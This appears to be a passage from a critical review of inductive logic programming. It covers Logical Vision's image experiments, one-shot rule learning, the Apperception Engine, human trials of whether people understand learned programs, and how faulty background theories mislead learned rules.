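The program explains the position of the highlight, the brighter part of the object, by inferring a light in the same direction. The learner invented three predicates with uninformative names. Muggleton and colleagues interpret one, clock_angle2, as "convex", meaning that the object bulges outwards. When they trained the system on hollow objects such as craters, it learned to infer a light in the opposite direction.

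One example was enough partly because the predicate for highlights and the relation between an object and a light source were built in. In effect, the learner only had to determine whether the light is on the same side as the highlight or on the opposite side. These two rules give opposite answers for every image, so one correctly labelled image can decide between them. A support vector machine has to learn from its examples that the bright side of the object matters.

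Logical Vision also used more than one image. Its edge model needed five images with boxes around the objects, and the researchers tested programs on the rest of the training data to choose one of the learner's settings. They also tried several sizes for the region the edge model examines. "One example" therefore means the one label for the direction of the light that was used in the final learning step.

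The support vector machines had more help locating the organisms. Automatic detection worked so poorly for them that the researchers gave them the object's position in every microscope image, including the test images. Logical Vision found the objects itself after training its edge model.

Logical Vision's accuracy stayed the same as the number of training images rose from 1 to 128. It learned from each image separately and chose the most frequent result, and the programs it chose were all equivalent. Muggleton and colleagues trace most of the errors to the edge model. A wrong edge point leads to a badly fitted shape, and the program then reasons correctly about an object that the image does not contain. They write that accuracy is limited unless someone trains a better edge detector, although they say in their conclusion, perhaps by mistake, that a better one would not help.

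Finding the object also took up most of the running time. On a laptop, this step took 9.5 seconds per microscope image and 6.4 seconds per moon image, while learning the program took about a thousandth of a second.

### Finding the ball in robot football

The third experiment used 377 frames from a robot's camera during a game of robot football. The ball has black and white patches, and the robots and field lines also have white areas. In 41 frames, the ball was partly hidden or touching another object, and in 40 there was no ball.

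A standard computer vision program first divided each frame into small regions of similar colour, known as superpixels. The facts given to the learner described the share of white, grey, black and green in each region and which regions were next to each other. From these it learned to recognise regions that belong to the ball. One learned program used an invented helper predicate, and without the helper it comes down to a single rule:

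```
ball_region(R) :- partly_white(R), next_to(R,S), mostly_green(S).
```

According to this program, a region belongs to the ball if it is partly white and next to a region that is mostly green. A person had defined "partly white" as more than 40% and at most 60% white.

Muggleton and colleagues compared the learner with a decision tree, using 128 frames for training and 249 for testing. The learner was more accurate at every training size, especially with few examples. However, the tree appears to have used only the colours of a single region, whereas the learner also had information about neighbouring regions. Both conditions in the learned program are useful, and the tree could not have expressed the second one. The experiment therefore supports relational learning over a decision tree with these inputs, but it does not compare programs with neural networks.

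The test set also contained equal numbers of ball regions and other regions, whereas in a real frame few regions belong to the ball. Suppose a frame has 200 regions, four of which belong to the ball. A program that finds all four but wrongly accepts 5% of the others would mark about ten false regions. Any white line or robot's foot on the green field could cause such an error. A second step fits a circle to the candidate regions, which should remove many of the errors and can also recover the outline of a partly hidden ball. The paper illustrates this step with three frames but gives no error rate for it.

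Muggleton and colleagues conclude that Logical Vision can work in real time, but they report no running time for the football system. The robots have about a thirtieth of a second to process each frame, and finding the object in the moon and microscope tests took roughly 190 to 285 times that long.

### What the program replaced

Logical Vision used no neural network in any of the three experiments, so in that sense it replaced one. In the real images, though, other components extracted much of the visual information. The moon and microscope tests relied on a trained edge model and hand-written shapes, and the football test relied on a program that divides images into regions and on hand-chosen colour thresholds. The learned programs contributed only a few rules that relate the resulting facts.

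An auditor can still check more in this arrangement than in a network that maps an image directly to "north". If the system gives the wrong direction for the light, the auditor can draw the fitted ellipse and the edge points over the picture and see whether they follow the object's outline. If they don't, the fault is in the edge model or the fitting procedure. If they do, it is in the highlight or the rules. The edge model is also much simpler than a modern vision network, because its input is only a count of grey shades in 100 pixels. But it is still a statistical model, so the auditor can only measure its error rate, as with a neural front end.

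The comparison provides little evidence about current vision networks. The moon, microscope and football tests included no neural network, and the support vector machines in the light experiment used two kinds of hand-designed features, published in 2002 and 2005. Developers now commonly start from a network already trained on a large collection of images, then adapt it to a new task with a few labelled examples. Muggleton and colleagues knew of such methods but wanted to study learning from scratch. Their results support the claim that knowledge of geometry can replace many training examples when no pretrained network is available, but an engineer who has one would need a different test.

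In Gao and colleagues' results on the Kandinsky patterns, the rule learner beat Gemini 2.5 Pro only on the pattern that combines several relations. Simple shape concepts that suit a logic program are therefore no longer reliably difficult for networks.

### Handwritten letters from one example

A later system applied the same idea to handwriting. Varghese and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2020), in *One-Shot Rule Learning for Challenging Character Recognition*, tested a method called one-shot hypothesis derivation on letters from Malayalam, a language of southern India. The method expresses the language bias itself as a logic program. A simplified version for one letter could be:

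```
letter(X) :- body(X).
body(X) :- four_junctions(X).
body(X) :- two_loops(X).
```

The learner uses these rules and the known facts to prove that a single example is the letter. If the example drawing has four junctions, one proof uses the first rule, the second rule and the fact about the junctions. Leaving out the fact and joining the two rules gives a hypothesis that no longer mentions the particular drawing:

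```
letter(X) :- four_junctions(X).
```

Other proofs give other hypotheses. The learner scores each hypothesis by adding the weights of the examples it covers, where negative examples have negative weights, and subtracting the length of the rule. Short rules that cover the letter and exclude the other letters therefore score higher.

With one positive example and one to four negative ones, the rule learner was on average more than 20 percentage points more accurate than a Siamese network (a pair of identical neural networks that judge how similar two images are). But the network received images, whereas the rule learner received a table listing the loops, junctions, arcs and stroke endings of 18 drawings, along with where each stroke began and ended. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the table, much as differences in inputs explained the apparent advantage of programs that choose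 an agent's actions.

The table also suggests that the learned rules are fragile. From one drawing of the letter "Aha" and one negative example each of "Eh" and "Uh", the system learned in effect that "Aha" has four junctions. Two other drawings in the table, which appear to show a different letter, also have four. The rule correctly excluded both negative examples, but a third with four junctions would have exposed the problem. Features also vary between drawings of the same letter. If the drawings are in order, the three of "Eh" have two, three and one junctions.

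The Siamese network was also a weak baseline. Varghese and Tamaddoni-Nezhad note that developers usually train such networks on large amounts of data, which their experiment did not provide. The design dates from 2015, and *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reported that Bayesian Program Learning, which represents concepts as simple probabilistic programs, outperformed the same type of network and reached human-level accuracy at recognising characters from one example.

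Learning characters from one example doesn't require programs either. *Learning from One and Only One Shot* (2022) describes a method without pretraining that measures how much one image must be distorted to look like another, then gives a new image the label of its nearest match. On the one-shot test of Omniglot, the handwritten character collection that includes the Malayalam letters, its error rate was 6.75%, compared with 4.5% for people. On MNIST, it reached 80% accuracy with one training image per digit and 90% with four. The method works directly from greyscale images, but the explanation it provides for a decision is a similar image, not a rule.

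### Finding the network and the rules together

*Making sense of sensory input* (2019) introduced the original version of the Apperception Engine, which looks for a theory that explains a sequence of observations. The theory consists of objects, their starting properties, rules for how the properties change, and constraints on which properties can hold together. A theory explains the sequence if running it from the start reproduces every observation. The observations had to be symbols already, such as "light a is on".

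Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of raw input*, extended the system to images. In their first experiment, it had to continue number sequences such as 0, 5, 1, 5, 2, 5, with each number shown as a handwritten digit. A neural network already trained on digits supplied the symbols. If it gave more than one digit a probability above 0.1, the system recorded all of them as possibilities, for example "this is a 0 or a 2". The engine then looked for a theory that explained the whole sequence, which could also resolve the ambiguous digits. Accuracy held up well with a few ambiguous images but fell with about ten, in sequences averaging 12 digits.

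The second experiment used Sokoban, a game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The system received pictures of 20 by 20 black or white pixels, some of them randomly flipped, along with the move the player made after each picture. Evans and colleagues did not use a pretrained network this time. They wrote a small binary neural network, whose values can only be 0 or 1, as part of a logic program. A solver then searched for the network's weights and the rules of the game at the same time, treating the task as one large set of logical conditions to satisfy.

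The system produced a theory with 12 rules from one sequence of 17 steps. Four rules describe how the man moves, four define invented predicates for a block being pushed in each direction, and four describe how a pushed block moves. Evans and colleagues checked that this theory predicts the result of every permitted move on every possible map of any size. The theory does not state which moves are permitted, so a player could not learn from it that a second block can prevent a move.

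The researchers wanted a perfect theory because small errors accumulate when a system plans ahead. A model that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 61% chance of being right for 50 steps in a row, and a 37% chance for 100. They compared the engine with two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Neither network became fully accurate, even with many more training sequences.

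However, only three of ten game sequences led to theories that were right about all the remaining steps, and only one of those theories was right for all maps. Evans and colleagues explain that most of the sequences did not contain enough information to determine the rules. They also told the system how to divide each picture into squares and how many objects and types of object to look for, and let it run for 48 hours on each sequence. The 17 pictures contain 6,800 pixels in total, far fewer than a single ordinary photograph. In a third experiment, they removed the information about spatial structure and the number of types, but the inputs were short strings of zeros and ones.

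The Sokoban system still uses a neural network for recognition, but an auditor can check that network completely. Each square has 25 black or white pixels, so there are 33,554,432 possible squares. A computer can run the network on all of them and list which ones are classified as a man, a block or an empty space. Such a list is impossible for photographs, since even the complete Sokoban picture, with 400 pixels, has about 10^120 possible versions.

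### Inventing visual concepts

Logical Vision and the Sokoban system both invented predicates, but both depended on shapes or squares that people had defined. In *Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues tried to reduce the number of concepts a person has to supply. Neural networks first identify the objects in a picture. The starting predicates cover only basic properties, such as an object's colour and shape, and the distance and direction between two objects.

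The system combines these predicates into candidate rules and scores each rule on necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the average probability the rule assigns to the positive pictures, and sufficiency is one minus the average probability it assigns to the negative pictures. The system can then use high-scoring rules as alternative definitions of a new predicate.

Suppose every positive picture contains two objects of the same colour. Six out of ten contain a blue pair and no red pair, the other four contain a red pair and no blue pair, and no negative picture contains either. If the networks make no mistakes, the rules for blue pairs and red pairs both have a sufficiency of 1, with necessities of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. An invented predicate that accepts either kind of pair scores 1 on both measures. This predicate only lists the colours of the pairs in the training pictures, so it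 would reject a pair of green objects, even though a reader might call it "same colour".

Sha and colleagues tested the system on two- and three-dimensional Kandinsky patterns. It classified most of them perfectly, which the researchers attribute to the limited range of colours, shapes and positions. One pattern, "full house", has 3,024 positive variations. The system could not find a predicate that covered all of them, and its accuracy was 90%.

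γILP starts without predicates for colour or shape. Gao and colleagues object that earlier systems received labels for the objects in an image, which they regard as giving away part of the answer. The symbols in γILP are instead the groups into which it sorts a pretrained network's outputs. When no relations are given, each variable in a learned rule stands for one group, so the number of groups limits the rules the system can express. An auditor who wants to know what a variable stands for has to look at the pictures in its group.

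Other recent work leaves perception outside the learner. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, also from 2026, uses Popper to learn the rules of a task from robot demonstrations. It assumes that the user has chosen the predicates and that there is already a function for turning each demonstration into facts. Whoever builds that function for a robot with a camera has to decide how it will recognise objects, and an audit of the learned rules would not cover that choice.

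## Whether people understand the programs that are learned

The case for learned programs assumes that people can read them. In a talk at the 2023 Dagstuhl seminar, recorded by Schmid and De Raedt, Lun Ai of Imperial College London said that the logic programming community had run very few experiments on whether its programs were comprehensible because it had assumed they were.

There were early reasons to doubt that people would understand symbolic programs. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recall in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that chess experts struggled to understand the decision trees that early programs learned for endgames. In 1983, William Clancey questioned whether anyone except the original author could sensibly modify a loosely structured set of if-then rules, such as those in the medical program MYCIN. His doubt is relevant to auditing because an auditor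 is always someone other than the author.

### Michie's criteria and a test of comprehension

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed judging learning systems partly by what they teach people. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people its hypothesis, so that they perform better than they would after studying the training data alone. Neural networks generally meet the weak criterion, and ILP systems meet the strong one because their output is a program. Only an experiment with people can show whether a system meets the ultra-strong criterion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes this criterion as a central objective for AI systems that do research, so that human scientists need not accept discoveries on authority.

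Muggleton and colleagues found no documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion before their own. They took their method from the reading tests that schools give to children, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it. The comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S, written C(S,P), is the mean accuracy with which members of S can use P to classify new cases drawn at random, after brief study and without seeing P again. If E is the set of examples and M(E) is the program that a learner M produces from them, the ultra-strong criterion requires

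C(S,M(E)) > C(S,E),

where C(S,E) is the accuracy of people who studied only the examples.

This definition measures something close to simulatability. It works poorly for rare relations such as grandparent if the cases are random, because a person who always answered "no" would nearly always be right. Muggleton and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing seven questions for each relation. They also relaxed the condition that participants not see the program again, showing it once more alongside the first question.

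### Familiar names and invented predicates

In April 2016, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had passed at least one course in Prolog, answered questions about four programs based on the family tree. The programs defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, but each used the name p for its target relation, and the students had to work out what it meant. Some students saw the names father and mother, while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes for the people. Two of each student's four programs included a helper predicate, p1, for "parent".

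Average scores were higher with familiar names on all four programs. The effect was statistically significant only for grandfather, where the researchers' model estimated a gain of about 1.5 questions out of seven (p = 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 3% of the time if names had no effect). The study tested three factors on each of four programs, making 12 comparisons. If no factor mattered and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 about 46% of the time. The consistent direction across the four programs is therefore better evidence that familiar names help than the single p-value is.

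The invented predicate did not help in general. The only sign of a benefit was on the great-grandparent relation, where it reduces the program from eight rules to three. Among students who had unfamiliar names and did not have to name the relation until the end, those with the invented predicate scored about 1.6 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). An invented predicate shortens a program but adds an unexplained name that the reader must decode, so it probably helps only when it saves a lot of reading.

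Students who could say what a relation was also answered more questions correctly:

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Mean score with correct name | Mean score with wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Asking students to name the relation before they answered the questions did not generally raise their scores. A correct name may therefore be more a sign of understanding the program than a cause of it. The low scores for ancestor suggest that recursion is hard to follow even in a short program, but ancestor always came last, and some students may have been tired or bored by then.

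The table also shows that people can misunderstand a program and still do fairly well on the test. Wrong names for grandparent were often too specific, such as "grandfather". A student with that misconception would answer five of the seven published questions correctly, which is almost exactly the average score of the students who gave a wrong name.

### A relation that students could not find themselves

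Everyone knows what a grandparent is, so the family programs could not show whether a learner can teach people something new. For a second experiment, with 43 students who also knew Prolog, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. The 21 family facts became reactions between substances with names such as aa and ab, and grandparent became "exothermic", a term for reactions that release heat. From a few test results, the ILP system Metagol learned four rules, one for each way of combining two reactions in a row. The rule for a q2 reaction followed by a q1 reaction is

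```
exothermic(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).
```

Under the four rules together, a pair is exothermic if any two reactions in a row lead from one substance to the other. The researchers asked 22 students to find the relation from the same test results. Thirteen tried to write it down, and one succeeded. Another student wrote only the rule shown above, which is correct but misses most cases.

The researchers excluded the student who had found the relation. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards (p < 0.001). A separate group of 21 students, who received the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that Metagol had met Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which no learning system had been shown to do before.

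The rules clearly helped, but the students probably learned less from them than the rise from 1.76 to 5.24 suggests. Five of the questions in this format are true or false and two have four possible answers, so guessing would give an average score of 3.0. The students scored below that before they saw the rules, most likely because many chose "don't know", which earned no points. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from students being more willing to answer. With the rules, one group scored 2.2 points above guessing and the other scored 1.3 above.

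The study also compared having the rules with having only the data. No group received a sentence such as "any two reactions in a row", which might have worked as well as the program or better.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Ai and colleagues extended the test to game strategies that require planning several moves ahead. They defined the explanatory effect of a learned program as the accuracy of people who study an explanation based on it minus the accuracy of people who study only the examples. The explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

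Their system, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses from a background theory that included the idea of a pair, meaning two marks in a line whose third square is empty. For wins in two moves, with X to play, it learned:

```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), win_2_1(B).
win_2_1(B) :- number_of_pairs(B,x,2),
              number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
```

X should move from position A to a position B where X has two pairs and O has none. O then cannot win on the next turn and can block only one pair. To win in three moves, X first makes one pair, which O must block, and then creates the two-pair position. The program for three-move wins has seven clauses once the reader removes redundant steps.

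Trials with ordinary noughts and crosses produced no consistent effect among undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, or workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands and win by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few players would notice.

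Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more. Everyone was told which training moves were correct, but only one group also saw explanations. The researchers had adapted these from MIPlain's rules into pictures and English sentences, so nobody had to read a logic program. The analysis covered the 58 of 90 online participants whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

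The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. On two-move wins, the group that saw them did better than the group that did not (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, scores in the group with explanations fell after training (p = 0.005). A common correction for testing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, leaving only the harmful result significant. A parallel trial with students at the University of Bamberg was too small to be conclusive, since its final comparison had two people in one group and seven in the other.

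### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", a range of complexity within which an explanation can help. The range depends on how much a person has to learn and how much work it takes to apply what they have learned.

The limit on learning treats a person as searching through possible programs, much as an ILP system does. If a group can understand at most n clauses, the largest space of programs its members can search is

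B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n),

where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of predicates and j the maximum number of conditions in a clause. An explanation should do harm if the program comes from a larger space than this, because people will remember only part of it and make mistakes when they use that part.

To estimate how many clauses people could manage, Ai and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies in writing, then counted how many of the three-move program's conditions about pairs each person mentioned correctly. Few online participants mentioned more than one, and few students mentioned more than two. The researchers concluded that the online group could manage about two clauses and the students about four. MIPlain had four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per clause, so each clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Two clauses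 give 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million, and the seven clauses for three-move wins give about 34 billion.

The limit on application is measured by the number of symbols a person has to keep in mind while working through the program. A noughts and crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board as a whole. Finding one legal move takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer with the old and new boards, and one for recording success. An explanation should help only if following it takes fewer symbols than solving the problem with the most basic concepts available. To find a two-move win, the player can count pairs instead of checking every reply. Finding a one-move win involves no such work to skip, because the player only has to look for a winning move.

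The theory fits all three results, but the researchers used the same trial to estimate its limits and to test them. The written answers may reflect motivation as well as understanding, especially among people paid to complete an online task. Because the other numbers in the formula are fixed for this game, the limit on learning amounts to a maximum number of clauses. Only a new trial with a different program could show whether the formula predicts more than a clause count would.

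The theory also assumes that people must remember the program. An auditor can keep it on the screen, make notes and run it on test cases, so the limits of two and four clauses are weak evidence of how much an auditor can handle.

### Teaching order

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand a complex program better if they learn its parts first. It used merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. The learning system needed three rules for sorting when it was given the relation for merging, and five when it wasn't.

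The participants, again recruited online, had to sort fruits by weight, comparing two at a time on a balance. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before they practised sorting, and others practised sorting first. Within each order, one group also saw explanations of merging that the researchers had generated from the learned rules. The analysis covered 79 of the 124 participants, leaving out those with unusually high or low scores on a reasoning test.

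People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task. Ai and colleagues also checked each person's sequence of comparisons against standard sorting methods, and argue that explanations helped people adopt better strategies. But among those who learned merging first, the group without explanations used merge sort in about 16 of 160 final tests and the group with explanations in about four. The group with explanations moved more towards quick sort, an efficient method that the explanations had not covered.

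This suggests reading a program's helper predicates before the rules that use them. It also strengthens the case for storing a learned relation under a meaningful name, which shortens the search as well.

### Explanations written by language models

The earlier game and sorting trials used templates, handwritten by experts, to turn rules into sentences. In a 2025 paper also called *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton and colleagues, now with Ai as lead author, tested whether language models could write the sentences instead.

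Hopper, an inductive logic programming system, learned a logic program for finding the faulty component in an electrical circuit. Its strategy is to choose tests that divide the possible locations of the fault as evenly as possible. With eight equally likely locations, a test that separates four from the other four yields one bit of information, while one that separates a single location from the other seven yields only 0.54 bits. Some language models described what each part of the program did, and others combined the descriptions into a plain explanation and rated the results.

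The language models acting as judges preferred these explanations to hand-written templates that had worked in earlier trials. Human experts still had to check the explanations, because some highly rated ones made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure. In the trial, participants studied the generated explanations, short explanations by experts, or examples alone. They then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list.

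The generated explanations gave no advantage over studying examples alone. The experts' short explanations helped participants who started with higher scores. Muggleton and colleagues call the results exploratory and suspect that the generated explanations were too complex for the task. The language models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may write better explanations, but a high rating from another model would not show that they do.

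An auditor who reads an English version of a program also depends on the translation. If the translation omits a condition, the auditor may approve a rule that the program does not contain. In the trials, the participants without programming experience all worked from English explanations, while everyone who read the logic programs directly had studied Prolog. The trials therefore provide no evidence that a typical inspector, lawyer or doctor could read the programs directly.

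### From applying a rule to finding a fault

None of these trials gave participants a faulty program and asked them to find the error, although this is a large part of an auditor's job. The programs were also tiny. The longest in the family experiment had eight rules, which readers could summarize in one phrase.

Applying a program correctly can even hide a fault in it. The faulty rule from the family example recognises grandparents only on the father's side. Someone who applied it perfectly would still answer all seven published grandparent questions correctly, because in every true case the parent linking grandparent and grandchild is the father. A perfect comprehension score would therefore not show whether the reader had noticed that the rule omits mothers.

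The best evidence on finding mistakes in transparent models comes from outside logic programming. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model multiplied features such as floor area by fixed numbers and added the results. Some participants could see these numbers, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but it made the same predictions in every condition, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented it.

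Participants who saw the numbers in the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but this ability did not help them notice when the model was wrong. Some of the apartments in the study had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced these far too high. Participants who could see the numbers were worse at correcting these prices than those who could not, even though the two-feature version showed that it relied on bathrooms.

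Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual apartments. In one later experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the numbers almost disappeared.

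These participants were members of the public judging prices, and the model was a formula, so the size of the effect may differ for auditors reading rules. Auditors can still easily adopt the remedies by writing down the expected answer for each test case before opening the program and asking the developers for a list of unusual cases.

The people who use a system every day may not check its logic for the auditor. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of screeners who made high-stakes decisions with help from a model, found no evidence that the screeners used explanations to correct errors in the model's logic. They had little time, analysed every case themselves and tended to disregard the model when they disagreed with it. A screener expressed interest in how the model worked in detail only once.

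People may also reject a correct program because they do not understand it. A working group on interpretability at the Dagstuhl seminar noted that this sometimes happens with FlashFill, which learns to transform text in spreadsheets from a few examples. A trial of how well people find faults would therefore need to include correct programs as well as faulty ones, and count false alarms as well as missed errors.

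Showing people near misses, an approach Schmid described, might help with both problems. A near miss is a case that narrowly fails to satisfy a concept, and it can make the concept's boundary clearer than an unrelated negative example can. In one study, participants judged near-miss explanations more helpful than other kinds, although this measured their preferences and not their accuracy. Jake and Ted are a near miss for the father's-side rule, which rejects them only because Alice is not Ted's father. A reader who knows what "grandparent" means can see the rule's fault from this case alone.

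## What happens to learned rules when the background theory is wrong

A reader who knows what "grandparent" means can find the fault in the father's-side rule by reading it. Other faults lie in the background theory, which a learned rule relies on to explain the examples. If that theory is wrong, a wrong rule can fit every example, and a correct rule can give wrong answers.

Cropper and Dumančić distinguish incorrect background theories from imperfect ones. In an incorrect theory, a relation holds when it should not, or fails to hold when it should. An imperfect theory lacks a useful relation or contains too many irrelevant ones. Cropper and Dumančić write that most ILP systems assume a perfect theory, which they consider a major limitation. A learner that forecasts the weather, for example, may depend on historical records that contain mistakes.

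### A missing predicate

Suppose the person who prepares the family data leaves out the eleven facts about mothers. The learner then has ten facts about fathers, and father is the only predicate it can use in the body of a rule. The positive examples are now (jake,harry) and (john,sam), and the negatives are still (jake,alice) and (bill,harry). The learner returns

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
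```

This rule fits all four examples, but it defines a father's father and finds only 6 of the 16 true pairs. All 6 are correct, so an auditor who checked only the program's positive answers would find no errors.

The choice of examples hid the gap. Two positives drawn at random from the 16 true pairs would both have been among those six only one time in eight. If (alice,bob) had been a positive alongside (jake,harry), no single rule of any length would fit. Jake appears in the facts only as a father and Alice only as a child, so no condition that mentions X can hold for both of them. A rule without such a condition would treat Jake and Bill alike, so it would accept the negative (bill,harry) along with the positive (jake,harry). A learner limited to one rule would return nothing, and the user would have a warning that something was missing.

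A learner that may use two rules can hide the gap again. If the user allows a fourth variable and requires both X and Y to appear in every body, the learner can keep the father's-father rule and add this one:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(Z,X), father(W,Y).
```

The added rule covers (alice,bob) and neither negative example, because Jake and Bill have no recorded fathers. It also makes everyone with a recorded father a grandparent of everyone with a recorded father, including themselves. Together the two rules yield 104 pairs, of which 8 are true. The program fits every example, even though the correct definition was never among the candidates. The earlier bound on the number of examples assumes that it is.

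### A false rule

Now restore the facts about mothers and the two rules for parent, and add a rule that a parent's spouse is also a parent:

```
parent(X,Y) :- married(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
```

The theory also includes the fact that John and Mary are married. The new rule seems reasonable, and it gives the right answer for Harry and Susan, who are the children of both. But it also makes John a parent of Mary's other son, Andy, whose father is not on record, so Jake and Matilda become Andy's grandparents. With this theory, the correct grandparent rule yields 18 pairs, two of them false if John is not Andy's father. Those errors would come from the new rule, so an auditor who edited the grandparent rule to remove them would be changing the wrong part of the program.

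The false rule can also change what the learner returns. Suppose a relative correctly reports that Jake is not Andy's grandfather, and the user adds (jake,andy) to the original negatives. The correct rule now covers a negative example, so Popper discards that rule.

The relative's information was accurate, but it led the learner to reject the correct definition. If rule bodies can use only the parent predicate, no single rule can replace that definition. Andy now has the same two parents as Harry, and a rule cannot tell them apart by Harry's children because Bob, in the other positive example, has none. If the user also allows father in the bodies, the learner returns the father's-side rule. That rule excludes Andy, since no fact lists John as his father, but it also excludes four true pairs.

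### What a proof establishes

A valid proof from the background theory B and the learned rules H guarantees its conclusion only if every statement in B and H is true. If a statement in B is false, the conclusion may be true or false. With the spouse rule in place, a computer can validly prove both that Jake is Harry's grandparent, which is true, and that he is Andy's, which is false.

Verification has the same limit. The earlier resolution proof about mothers' mothers shows what follows from the recorded facts about mothers, but not whether those facts are correct. Missing facts can also mislead an auditor who is testing a prohibition. If a company register omits the shared owner of two companies, the program treats them as unrelated under the closed-world assumption, and a forbidden loan between them passes the test.

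A contradiction in the theory can alert the user to an error. The spouse rule causes no contradiction on its own, because ordinary rules only add conclusions. But if the theory also named Paul as Andy's father and included a constraint that nobody has three parents, Andy would violate it by having John, Mary and Paul as parents. The user would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the error was in the spouse rule, the marriage record or the statement about Paul.

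### A hill or a crater

When a program interprets images, its background theory includes definitions and assumptions about how a scene produces a picture. For example, the football rule that Logical Vision learned accepts regions that are "partly white", which the researchers defined as between 40% and 60% white. In a preprint of the same paper, Muggleton and colleagues set the upper limit just below 100%. A region that is 80% white is "partly white" only under the preprint's definition, so the same learned rule can accept or reject it depending on which definition is used.

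Assumptions about light can reverse an interpretation. A round shape with a bright lower edge could be a hill lit from below or a crater lit from above. People usually assume that light comes from the top of a picture, so an upside-down photograph of a crater can look like a hill.

Logical Vision turns images into facts about shapes before it learns rules. After training on images of the moon and microscopic organisms, it added the assumption that the main object is convex to its program. The program applies this assumption to any object the system finds in a new picture, so given a crater, it would place the light on the wrong side.

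The rule that the system learned from hollow objects reverses the direction. With readable names and its parts joined together, it is

```
highlight_direction(Object,Spot,Dir) :-
    highlight(Object,Spot), concave(Object),
    light_source(Lamp), light_source_angle(Object,Lamp,Opp),
    opposite(Opp,Dir).
```

The researchers put this rule and the one for convex objects into the background theory. They also supplied facts about the camera and the brighter part of the object, together with a recursive rule for the path of light:

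```
light_path(X,X).
light_path(X,Y) :- unobstructed(X,Z), light_path(Z,Y).
```

Muggleton and colleagues claim that Logical Vision can invent a general recursive theory of light. Their program listings, however, show that they supplied the recursive rule as part of the background theory. Under this rule, light can travel from X to Y if it has a clear path to some point Z and can continue from there. The system learned the rules that relate highlights to shape.

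They then gave the system a picture of a crater on Mars and asked it to infer the object's shape and the source of the light. It returned four explanations:

| Source of the light | Direction of the light | Shape of the object |
|---|---|---|
| A separate lamp | South | Convex |
| A separate lamp | North | Concave |
| The bright patch itself | South | Convex |
| The bright patch itself | North | Concave |

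Muggleton and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the bright patch is the light source. The last explanation also seems to place the patch to the north, although the highlight is on the south side. The theory apparently had no rule connecting a light source's direction with its position in the picture.

The system flags ambiguity by returning every explanation that fits its theory, so a user can see that the picture is consistent with more than one shape. This works only if the theory contains the right alternatives. Without the rule for concave objects, the system would have returned only the two convex explanations. Both would have given the wrong shape, and the user would have had no sign of ambiguity. The demonstration used one picture, so it does not show how often the method would catch a real ambiguity.

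### Errors from an object detector

*Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024) measured how errors in the background facts impair learning. A neural network detected objects in satellite images and gave each detection a confidence score. The learners used these detections as background facts to find a rule for images that show a vehicle on a bridge. The test set had 11 positive images and 297 negative ones. Both groups contained vehicles and bridges, so a learner could not succeed by checking only which objects were present.

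The researchers compared an easy set of images, which left out crowded scenes and wrong labels, with harder sets that included them. The full set had 15 difficult images where the detector had made mistakes and two with wrong labels. On this set, performance fell to zero for both basic Popper and a graph neural network, which learns from objects and the relations between them. Versions of Popper that tolerate wrong labels performed very poorly, at about the same level as support vector machines.

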